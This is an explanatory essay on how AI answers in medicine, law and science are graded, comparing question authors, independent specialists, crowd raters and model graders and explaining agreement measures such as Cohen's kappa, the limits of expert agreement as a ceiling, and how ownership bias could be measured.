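# Who should grade AI answers in specialist domains, and what graders' disagreements reveal

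## What does it mean to grade a specialist answer, and how is agreement measured?

Researchers and companies grade AI models' answers to find out how good a model is and to train a better one. In medicine, law, science and mathematics this is hard, because few people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a person with pancreatic cancer asks an AI system which foods to avoid, and the system tells them to cut out high-fat foods. That answer is wrong, but most laypeople would accept it. Health advice has warned against fat for decades, and the pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, so eating less fat seems sensible when the pancreas is sick. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* lists no food that patients must avoid because of the cancer. It advises patients who have lost weight to avoid low-fat products, to cook with full-fat milk, butter or ghee,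 and to take a larger dose of replacement enzymes with fattier meals.

The example comes from a dispute between Google and the Guardian, a British newspaper. The Guardian ran health searches on Google and showed the AI-written summaries to charities and medical experts. According to Search Engine Journal, Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice to avoid high-fat foods "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous. Google replied that the vast majority of its summaries are factual and that many of the newspaper's examples came from incomplete screenshots. Lay readers are poorly placed to settle such a dispute. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI medical answers about as valid, complete and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

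### Who grades, and what the grade is about

Four kinds of grader could mark the diet answer. The originating author is the person who wrote the question, the reference answer or the research paper that the AI answer is graded against; here, perhaps a dietitian who set the question and wrote down what a good reply must contain. An independent specialist would be another dietitian who had no part in writing the question or those requirements. A crowd rater is a paid or volunteer grader without training in the field, usually recruited through an online platform. A model grader is an AI model that grades answers, also called an LLM (large language model) judge or an autograder.

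One person can hold several of these roles. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had computer scientists grade AI research reports that answered other people's questions close to their expertise, and later reports that answered questions they had written themselves. The originating author knows best what the question was meant to find out, but may show ownership bias, a tendency to grade by closeness to one's own work or views instead of by merit.

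Expert grading is expensive, which explains much of the interest in the other graders. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also had to judge each report on separate qualities. Expert grading costs more in law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 judgments from practising attorneys on just 30 legal tasks and valued the attorneys' time at roughly $48,500, though much of the work was unpaid. A model grader can do the same work in minutes.

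Graders need to know which quality they are grading, because an answer can do well on one of correctness, completeness, usefulness and safety and badly on another. A reply stating only that no food is forbidden would be correct but incomplete, since it leaves out the enzymes. A reply that summarises the clinical literature on enzyme dosing might be correct and thorough but not help the patient decide what to cook. The low-fat advice is incorrect, and it is also unsafe because it cuts calories for someone who may already be losing weight.

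Usefulness and safety are especially easy to confuse, because a pleasant answer feels useful. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked 94 American adults to rate emotional-support replies that an AI model had written in the role of a friend or of a therapist. The raters found the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. But when the researchers measured specific behaviours, they found a difference that the helpfulness ratings didn't show. The friend-style replies more often endorsed the user's own account of who or what was to blame, which could entrench a person's distress.

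Specialists who grade answers on the same qualities can still weigh those qualities differently. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert's overall preferences followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another's depended heavily on whether citations supported the claims. The two experts could therefore see the same strengths and weaknesses in a report and still reach different overall verdicts.

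### Formats and uses

*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) sorts the ways of grading legal answers by whether the grader is a human or a model and by what the grader compares the answer with. The grader may judge the answer on its own or compare it with a reference answer, general criteria, criteria written for the particular task, or another answer. Most of the evidence on AI answers comes from three of these formats.

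A reference answer, or answer key, is the answer that graders treat as correct when they mark others. It works well where the answer is a number or a name, but less well where several answers are defensible. Nagl points to a rule of German examination law that bars examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong merely because it takes a different approach from the model solution. The rule reflects the view among examination lawyers that a grade applies a stated standard to an answer, and that the examiner must be able to justify it. Computer scientists often judge an automatic grader by how well it predicts the human grade instead. A grader can predict human grades well and still give marks that can't be justified this way, for instance by giving the right mark for a bad reason.

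A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, against which a grader checks an answer. One could easily turn Pancreatic Cancer UK's page into a rubric, with a point each for saying that the cancer doesn't require avoiding any food, recommending more calories and protein after weight loss, and matching the enzyme dose to the fat in the meal, and a deduction for recommending low-fat products. The legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used similarly give points for structure, style and substance and deduct them for invented or irrelevant material. A rubric records why an answer got its score, but it gives no credit for merits its writer didn't foresee.

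In a pairwise choice, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one. This is a form of holistic judgment, which means giving an overall verdict on one answer, or choosing between two, without separate criteria. The case for pairwise choice goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. The attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study likewise recovered an intended order of quality better by comparing answers than by scoring them. The weakness of pairwise choice is that one answer wins even when both make the same mistake, such as telling the patient in the diet question to avoid fat.

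Grades in any of these formats can be used to measure AI models or to train them. To measure models, researchers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which they grade several models and compare the totals. In training, grades serve as a reward signal, the score that the model is adjusted to increase. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the first model so that the second scores its answers higher. More recently, developers have begun to reward models through rubrics. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes the basic method, in which a model grader checks each answer against explicit criteria and its judgments become the reward. Grading errors misrank models on a benchmark, and in training they teach the model to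 repeat whatever earned the mistaken reward.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that human supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues (2016) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). Amodei and colleagues posed the problem of making limited human oversight suffice for training, and Bowman and colleagues applied the term to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

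### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The true grade of most specialist answers can't be measured directly, so researchers have two graders mark the same answers and compare their marks. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. For example, if two specialists each pass or fail the same 100 answers, their percentage agreement is the number they both pass plus the number they both fail.

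| | Second specialist passes | Second specialist fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First specialist fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 answers, so percentage agreement is 85%. Much of that agreement could be chance, because both specialists pass nearly everything, and two graders who do so will agree most of the time whatever the answers are like. If the first passed 88 answers at random and the second passed 87 at random, both would pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the answers on average and both would fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%, for a total agreement of 78.12%.

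Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what the graders' pass rates would produce in this way. The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa, from 1960, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, writes as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance would give. Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. For the two specialists it comes to (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or 0.0688 / 0.2188, which is about 0.31. Of the room that chance left for real agreement, they filled less than a third.

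The two specialists mostly disagreed about which answers should fail. At least one of them failed 20 of the answers, but both failed only 5 of those 20. That is a poor record for graders meant to catch bad medical advice, and the 85% agreement figure doesn't show it.

Kappa also depends on how common passes are. If the two specialists still split on 15 answers but agreed on passing 45 and failing 40, agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would rise to 0.70. So a low kappa can come from a lopsided set of answers as well as from graders who see things differently. James calls this the kappa paradox, and *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) gives a clear example. For one of its languages, three annotators put a two-way label on benchmark questions, and any two of them agreed 89% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders, was only 0.25, with a margin of error that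 reached below zero. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected by lopsided labels, was 0.88 on the same data. For the two specialists' original verdicts, AC1 would be about 0.81, compared with a kappa of 0.31. Because the two measures can differ this much, it makes sense to look at the table of verdicts itself.

Researchers often describe kappa values as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the cut-offs for these labels are conventions without general acceptance. Kappa estimates from small samples are also imprecise. Chi and colleagues' two clinically trained raters reached a kappa of 0.40 when judging how far replies endorsed the user's view. With only 60 replies, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, or from near chance to respectable agreement.

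Where graders use a scale instead of pass or fail, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to any number of graders and most kinds of scale. Without this correction, counting near misses as agreement can make graders seem more consistent than they are. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored AI reasoning about human-rights cases from 1 to 5 and came within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.09. The two figures are compatible because two people who picked at random among 3, 4 and 5 would come within one point of each other 78% of the time.

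### Ranks, single answers and whole systems

Correlation is a looser measure. It shows whether the answers that one grader scores high are also the ones that the other scores high. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two graders' rankings. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of answers that both graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means that the graders order 70% of pairs the same way and 30% the opposite way.

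Correlation does not measure differences in strictness. If an examiner gives every script three points fewer than a colleague does, their scores correlate perfectly, but the examiner fails students the colleague would pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, therefore reports several statistics: correlations for ordering AI systems, the average distance in points for strictness, and kappa for agreement on pass or fail.

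Researchers can measure agreement between graders on individual answers or on whole AI systems. Answer-level agreement compares the graders' verdicts on each answer separately. For system-level agreement, researchers first average the grades each system received over many questions, then compare the averages. Hwang and colleagues reported both for a model grader and human experts who judged research reports from six systems. Kendall's tau was 0.25 for individual reports and 0.40 for systems.

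Averaging over many questions helps because scattered errors tend to cancel out. Suppose one system always gives the better answer, and a grader picks the better of two answers only 60% of the time. If the grader's errors are independent, the grader has about a 97% chance of preferring that system on a majority of 100 questions. A grader can therefore be good enough to rank models but far too unreliable to tell a patient whether a particular answer is safe. Training needs something close to the reliability required to judge a single answer, because it rewards answers individually.

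The proviso about independent errors matters. In the same study, human experts consistently ranked the reports of one system, Elicit, lower than the model grader did. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had reformatted Elicit's reports. A bias like this affects every report from the system, so adding more questions does not average it out. When the researchers left Elicit out, the system-level tau rose from 0.40 to 0.70. Six systems form only fifteen pairs, so one misplaced system changes tau a lot.

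Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Hwang and colleagues found that graders agreed much more when they compared three systems of clearly different quality than when they compared six systems, several of which were close. Agreement on an easy comparison is therefore weak evidence of agreement on a hard one.

### Why expert agreement makes a misleading ceiling

A model grader could agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If two cardiologists agree on 68% of answers, it is arithmetically possible for a model to agree with cardiologists on more than 68%. Agreement between experts is therefore not the upper limit for other graders, though it is commonly treated as one.

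Suppose that each expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no items and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), which makes 68%. If three experts vote, the majority is right when all three are right (51.2%) or exactly two are (38.4%), which makes 89.6%. A fourth grader with the same accuracy and independent errors agrees with that majority about 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104). This grader is no more accurate than any of the experts, but it appears to exceed the ceiling set by agreement between two experts by about six points.

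The 68% figure measures how often two individual experts agree, and both make errors. The 74% figure measures how often a grader who also makes errors agrees with the majority of a panel, whose individual errors have partly cancelled. A grader that is right only about 73% of the time would agree with the majority 68% of the time, so a company could report that its model grader "matches human agreement" when the model is worse than every expert on the panel. Even a perfect grader would agree with the majority only 89.6% of the time, because the majority is wrong on the rest.

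Averaging grades across a panel can make them much more reliable. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 would mean that differences between graders played no part, one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. The standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts this increase. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 0.96 for 17 professors and about 0.81 for just three.

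*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used a simulation to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Two artificial annotators labelled items yes or no with some randomness. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labelled 100 new items. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model achieved this without a panel vote, by learning the tendency behind the noisy labels and applying it without the noise. When the annotators also relied on information that the model could not see, and that information mattered enough, the model agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

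Real graders produce the same pattern. Chi and colleagues' two experts agreed on endorsement at the kappa of 0.40 mentioned above, while two model graders reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the two experts. The researchers caution that this doesn't show the models outperformed the humans, since averaging had removed some of each expert's quirks. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. Four people labelled 168 images, and pairs of them agreed at an average kappa of 0.53. The model grader scored 0.73 against the majority, higher than any pair of humans. In the like-for-like comparison, against the four people one at a time, it scored between 0.53 and 0.58, roughly level with one more human annotator.

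The choice of agreement measure can also make a model grader look worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a model grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of answers but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a lenient test, because each expert on the panel gives the grader another chance to match. To interpret any agreement figure, readers need to know who the other graders were, how many there were, and how the researchers combined their verdicts.

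### Agreement is not accuracy

The ceiling example assumed that graders make errors independently, but people who trained in the same place, read the same textbook or absorbed the same folk wisdom tend to make the same mistakes. If a hundred crowd raters all believe that cancer patients should avoid fat, they will agree perfectly on the diet answer and all be wrong. Similarly, if a panel of specialists shares one mistaken belief that affects a fifth of the items but are otherwise correct, they will agree with each other on every item while being right on only 80% of them, and a grader who knew the truth would look like the outlier.

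In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found two groups of human raters who were each consistent but whose scores had almost nothing in common. Three experts and five crowd raters had scored the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. One model grader's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowd's. Carelessness does not explain the crowd's scores, because each crowd rater's scores correlated at above 0.6 with the average of the other four. But the crowd's scores varied with the article and hardly at all with which system had written the summary, so they were useless for comparing systems. Narayanan could not identify the cause, and the two groups had followed different procedures. The experts saw each other's scores before a second round, while the crowd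 raters worked anonymously in a single round. Both groups passed the standard reliability check, which measures only consistency within a group.

Model graders can form a consistent group in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the human-rights study, three model graders agreed with each other on comprehensiveness at 0.41, far above the humans' 0.09, but each correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Similar models easily agree with each other. But the humans agreed so little among themselves that the weak correlation doesn't prove the models were wrong.

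To test whether a grader is accurate, researchers need a standard that is independent of the grades. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide one. In law, Yang and colleagues point out, even the outcome of a case is not a suitable standard, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side. They instead varied the instructions to one AI model to produce answers at three intended levels of quality, then checked which graders ranked them in the intended order. This avoids defining quality by the grades being tested, but it works only if the answers meant to be better really were better.

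## Does the person who wrote the question grade its answers best?

The person who wrote a question is probably the best judge of whether an answer gives what the question asked for. It is much less clear whether question writers grade fairly when an answer uses an approach they would not have taken, because hardly anyone has measured this.

### What authors know

Some of the best evidence in favour of question writers comes from web search. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid assessors in the United States to pick queries from their own Google history, and collected 23,530. They showed assessors two lists of ten search results and asked which they would prefer if they had typed the query. Each query went to its owner (the person who had typed it) and to five other assessors, with no hint of whose it was.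 In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one list worse. One experiment did this by dropping the third word of the query, so someone who had searched for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" also saw the results for "Chase Freedom double warranty". In all five, owners preferred the better list more strongly than the other assessors did.

Owners had already seen Google's results for their queries, which gave them an advantage unrelated to judgment. In three of the experiments, the better list was Google's top ten, and an owner might have picked it because it looked familiar. But in the other two, both lists consisted of Google's first result followed by results ranked 12th or lower, so neither looked like the page the owner remembered, and owners still did better. A harder objection to answer is that the researchers used Google's own ranking to decide which list was better.

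The person who wrote a query knows why they wrote it. Likewise, whoever wrote the diet question knows whether they had in mind a patient who is losing weight, and so whether a list of forbidden foods would fail to address what they were asking.

Researchers who pose a question also know its literature and the dead ends. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Authors from the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. One of these reviewers, Viet Nguyen, identified two earlier papers that the agent's work largely repeated. Kirgis and colleagues argue for using authors in large part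 because a conference reviewer with only a few hours and no stake in the question might miss this kind of problem.

People who write questions can also supply requirements that nobody has written down. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own papers and said what each would have to achieve to succeed. An AI model expanded these proposals into full task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One edit added that a new method and the old one must learn from exactly the same data, because otherwise comparing them would mean little. Another corrected the AI's draft, which treated a certain quantity as a general warning sign of large errors, when the original paper had shown this only for models trained to take that quantity into account.

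### Three forms of ownership bias

A question writer with ownership bias may mark down valid answers that take a different approach from their own, such as a correct algebraic proof when their own proof used geometry. They may also favour answers that share their method, terms or citations. Some reference answers contain errors, and the writer may defend a faulty one by marking a correct answer wrong for contradicting it. Some model graders show a similar bias towards text they generated themselves.

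Someone who has spent months on one approach sees its strengths at once and has to work to see those of another, so they can favor their own approach without being vain.

Ownership bias is hard to detect because knowledge can produce the same grades. An author who marks down a route different from their own may have tried it and watched it fail. Praise can be ambiguous too. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, both sets of authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and remarked that they resembled their own early ideas. The reviews don't show whether the authors liked the hypotheses because they were familiar or because they were good, which could also be why the authors had once thought of them.

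Ownership bias is a less plausible explanation for the two rejections because AI reviewers that had never seen the authors' papers raised many of the same objections, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond the experiments. The AI reviewers were milder, mostly giving a "weak reject" where the authors rejected outright. Because both rejected papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

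The edits that Lee and colleagues published show that question writers can widen the range of acceptable answers as well as narrow it. In a problem about simulating forces between atoms, the AI's draft rubric required a particular software setting. The scientist replaced it with the physical condition behind the setting, that an isolated atom has zero energy, which a researcher could meet in more than one way. But the draft had also left open whether to describe several metals with one scheme or give each its own, and the same scientist added that a uniform scheme would score higher. That preference may be sound judgment, since a method that carries over from one metal to another is more useful, or it may be taste, but the agents could read the rule before they started.

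### How authors rate their own papers

If authors overrate their own work, they are likely to grade answers too harshly when comparing them with it. Peer review lets us check whether authors do overrate their work, because other people rate the same papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021. The median prediction was a 70% chance of acceptance, although the survey had told authors that the conference usually accepted about 21% of papers. It accepted 25.8% that year. Predictions of up to about 35% matched actual acceptance rates well, but above that level, papers with higher predictions were no more likely to be accepted.

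These figures come from about 27% of the possible author–paper pairs, and an author who feared that reviewers might see the answers had a reason to exaggerate. Authors were also predicting what reviewers would do, and an author can misjudge reviewers without misjudging the paper. Gardner and colleagues (2012), cited by Rastogi and colleagues, asked about quality directly in a smaller survey at an engineering-education conference. They found that 75% of the authors who replied rated their own paper above the average of its reviewers' ratings.

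Authors look like better judges when they rank several of their own papers, which is a fairer test because they wrote all of them. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from the conference, since two independent committees that reviewed the same papers in a parallel experiment that year reached different decisions on 23% of them. So authors seem to be better at ranking their papers than at judging how good each one is. If this carries over to AI answers, it would be wiser to ask authors to rank several AI answers than to ask them to compare one with their own paper.

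Which author does the grading also matters. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference. Rastogi and colleagues use this result against a proposal by Su (2021), which treats the author's own ranking as a gold standard and adjusts reviewers' scores to fit it.

Reading criticism does not reliably lower an author's opinion either. After seeing the reviews, more than 30% of responding authors whose papers the conference later rejected said they thought more highly of the paper's contribution than before. The response rate for this question was only about 12%, and reviews of a rejected paper can still contain praise. Still, the result suggests that showing question writers a critic's objections would do little to reduce any attachment to their own answers.

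### Other people's questions against one's own: ScholarQA-CS2

Hwang and colleagues at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI studied this question more closely than the peer-review surveys, which are about authors judging their own work. They had experts grade AI answers both to their own questions and to other people's. Their benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, asks AI systems to write cited reports on computer science questions. A model grader scores each report on four qualities: whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether it covers the necessary points, whether its citations support the claims they accompany, and whether its claims have full support.

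In the near-expert setting, four experts each chose five benchmark questions in or near their own field and graded three reports per question. Each question gave three pairs of reports to compare, so the 20 questions gave 60 pairs. In the deep-expert setting, five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, which gave 25 questions and 75 pairs. The experts scored each report on the four qualities, then ranked the three reports by overall preference. The researchers counted how often the model grader agreed with the expert on which report in a pair was better, or that the two were tied.

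| What the expert judged | Model agreed, other people's questions | Model agreed, own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four qualities | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model can estimate how a researcher from a neighbouring area would grade but can't yet reproduce the judgment of someone with deep expertise. They recommend that studies needing such expertise have experts write their own questions.

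The samples are too small to support that conclusion. When the four qualities were averaged, the model agreed with the experts on 40 of 60 pairs in one setting and 44 of 75 in the other. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 24. This interval is too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent, but the three pairs from each question share the same reports and each expert contributed 15 pairs. The change in agreement also varied by quality, rising by 11 points on relevance, falling by 10 on whether claims had full support, and staying almost the same on the other two.

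Even if the fall is real, it could have causes other than authorship. The experts knew the topics of their own questions more deeply, so knowledge and authorship changed together. The questions also changed, from queries typed by real users to ones specialists wrote about their own areas, and the automated process that produced the model's list of necessary points may have worked less well on the new questions. The group of experts changed too, because its one mathematician took part only in the deep-expert setting. Finally, the researchers had lost access to Elicit, one of the systems in the comparison, and replaced it with Falcon.

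Replacing Elicit's reports with Falcon's should, if anything, have raised agreement, since the experts and the model had disagreed about Elicit's reports earlier in the study. This is only weak evidence of a real effect, because Falcon's reports may have been closer in quality to the rest and so harder to rank.

Even a clean result would have shown only that question authors and the model disagree, not which was right. The coverage question, for example, asked experts whether the report covered every aspect of the answer they had expected. This is a demanding and useful test when the author has deep knowledge, but an author with a fixed idea of the answer may grade by closeness to that idea. The coverage results don't help distinguish these cases, because agreement rose slightly while the rank correlation between the model and experts fell from 0.49 to 0.21.

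Hwang and colleagues then asked the experts to review 151 passages on whose relevance they and the model had disagreed. The passages came from the ten questions in each setting with the most disagreement, and the experts saw the model's reasons where it had given any. They could keep their own judgment, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Experts kept their own judgment 15% to 17% of the time in both settings. They switched to the model's judgment more often on other people's questions and called the difference subjective more often on their own.

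People did not keep their own judgment more often on questions they had written, as they should have if authorship simply made them stubborn. But someone who didn't want to concede could have answered "subjective" instead. The researchers think that people outside their speciality had less knowledge to rely on and found the model's explanations helpful. That is plausible, but nobody checked whether the model was right when people deferred to it. The difference between the settings was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although the test treated the 151 passages as independent when at most five people had judged them.

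More importantly, these authors had written only the questions. They had no reference answer to defend and no finished paper on the same question to compare the reports with, so the study was unlikely to detect the stronger forms of ownership bias.

### When the author's own paper is the yardstick

The scientists in *Into the Unknown* had written the papers the AI systems were trying to extend, so they had much more of their own work to be attached to. Lee and colleagues had nine AI agents attempt 15 follow-ups each. They used a model to grade the resulting 135 papers against the conditions the scientists had set, and none of the papers met all of them.

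To test whether the model grader could be trusted, the researchers gave the original papers' authors three AI-written follow-ups each, in random order and without the agents' names. The authors knew that an AI had written them. For each follow-up, they said whether it had achieved its goal, what major weaknesses they would point out as reviewers, and whether it came anywhere near their original paper in scientific quality or impact. The researchers split the replies into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubrics addressed each one and, if so, whether the model grader's verdict matched the author's.

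| Question to the author | Criticisms | Rubric addressed | Model agreed, where addressed | Addressed and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94.0% | 83.2% | 78% |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 75.3% | 63.6% | 48% |

The figures pool all criticisms, and the last column combines the two before it. Averaging paper by paper instead raises the rubric's coverage on the last question to 89% and the model's agreement to 69%.

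The perfect result on the first question shows mainly that the scientists were consistent with themselves, because they were judging by conditions they had already approved. Agreement may also have been easy to reach, because all 135 papers had failed the rubric for their goal, and a grader that always answers "not achieved" will match an author who does the same. Setting conditions in advance still prevents an author from inventing a new requirement after seeing an unfamiliar approach, but it does not remove a preference that the author wrote into the conditions at the start.

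Agreement was weakest on the question that asked authors to compare the AI paper with their own. Ownership bias could have the most effect here, especially since some of the original papers had hundreds of citations and their authors had good reason to be proud of them. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the difficulty of using a model to judge quality and impact, which go beyond the necessary conditions in the rubrics.

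The two criticisms they discuss in detail support their explanation. One scientist complained that the writing did not lead the reader through the findings. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, although the model grader had rated its discussion of the literature as substantive. Any careful specialist could have made either complaint, and neither depends on how close the paper came to the author's own approach. Two examples out of 73 can't rule out the bias, though, and the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for the model's agreement from 50% to 80%. An independent specialist answering the same questions about the same papers would have made the result much easier to interpret.

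### Authors and independent specialists on the same material

Studies in which authors and independent specialists grade the same AI answers are hard to find. Kirgis and colleagues used only authors as graders. They mention concurrent work by Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in the natural sciences, in which specialists other than the original authors compared AI papers with published ones. Comparing the two studies doesn't show whether authors grade better, because the papers, fields and AI systems differ as well as the graders.

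In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared judgments of search results' relevance from experts who had created the search topics, experts who had not, and non-experts who had not. The three groups agreed poorly on individual documents, and their judgments led to small but consistent differences in search systems' scores and rankings. Bailey and colleagues preferred the topics' creators as judges and doubted that people without expertise could replace them. Chouldechova and Mease add that the creators in this study agreed more with the other experts than with the non-experts. They also cite an analysis by Voorhees, who found that whether judges had created the topics made no substantial difference to how search systems compared.

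*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a similar result. Two new annotators per topic rejudged a search collection from 2019, and the ranking of systems stayed stable even though assessors agreed poorly. The researchers also scored the annotators as if they were search systems, using the official judgments as the key. They put a reasonable upper limit at about 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match with the official judgments, and found that the best systems could no longer be distinguished from the people. Above that level, a higher score may only mean that a system has learned the official judges' preferences. A benchmark that relies on one author's idea of a good answer runs the same risk.

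The search studies suggest that independent experts can often replace question writers for ranking systems, but that the choice of grader matters more for individual answers. The studies provide little evidence about ownership bias, because someone who invents a search topic usually hasn't written any of the documents in the results and loses nothing if an unexpected document turns out to be the best.

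### How to isolate ownership bias

To separate ownership bias from ordinary strictness, a study needs authors and independent specialists to grade two sets of equally good answers. Answers in one set resemble the author's solution, and answers in the other do not. The bias is then

B = (Aₛ − Iₛ) − (A_d − I_d)

where A is the authors' average score, I is the independent specialists' average score, s marks the similar answers and d the different ones. In words, it is the gap between authors and independents on answers that resemble the author's solution, less the same gap on equally good answers that do not.

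Suppose that authors give the similar answers 8.0 out of 10 and the different ones 6.0, while independent specialists give them 7.5 and 7.0. The gap is 0.5 on the similar answers and −1.0 on the different ones, so B is 1.5 points. If the authors had instead given 6.5 and 6.0, they would have been one point harsher than the specialists on both sets, and B would be zero. They would be strict but would not favour their own approach. B also excludes any preference that the whole field has for the author's method, because the independent specialists share it.

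If the different answers contain a flaw that only the authors know enough to see, B will be positive even though the authors are right. The study therefore has to establish that the answers are equally good without relying on either group of graders. This is easiest in mathematics, where a computer can check that two proofs using different methods both establish the same theorem, although one may still be clearer than the other. In medicine, researchers could use two treatment plans that a clinical guideline accepts equally. Law would be harder, because a separate panel with opinions of its own would have to set the standard.

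The roles should also rotate. Two specialists in the same narrow field can each write questions and solutions, then both grade all the answers. Each is then the author for half of the answers and the independent specialist for the other half, so differences between them in temperament and general knowledge largely cancel. Chouldechova and Mease used this arrangement in their search experiments, where every assessor could judge both their own queries and other people's. First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics, keeps problem authors and referees separate, which avoids the bias but doesn't measure it.

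To test whether question writers defend their own faulty reference answers, a study must also compare the grades they give to answers that repeat the reference's mistake and answers that avoid it. The independent specialists should also see the reference when they grade. Otherwise, the study could mistake the influence of any official-looking answer for loyalty to one's own.

Such a study need not be large. If the gap between the author's score and the independent grader's score on a single answer has a standard deviation of 2 points, 63 answers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point bias at the 5% significance level. This holds as long as the answers come from enough different authors to count as statistically independent. Each of the 126 answers would need two grades, one from the author and one from an independent grader. At the pace at which Hwang and colleagues'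 experts ranked reports, and their average pay of $31 an hour, the grading would cost a little over $2,000. Finding or writing the pairs of equally good answers would take far more work.

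## How often is the author's own answer wrong?

On hard questions, authors get their own answers wrong more often than early reviews suggested. Audits of two of the best-known tests of AI models, FrontierMath and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, found faults in about two-fifths of the questions. Some faults were in the question's wording and others in the answer, but either can cause a correct AI answer to be marked wrong.

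### How experts make and check a key

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians produced 100 research-level questions. Each contributor entered a question with a single answer that would be hard to guess. Five AI models attempted it, and model graders compared their answers with the contributor's. If no more than three models matched, the contributor then wrote a full solution. In several cases, writing the solution revealed that the contributor's original answer was wrong.

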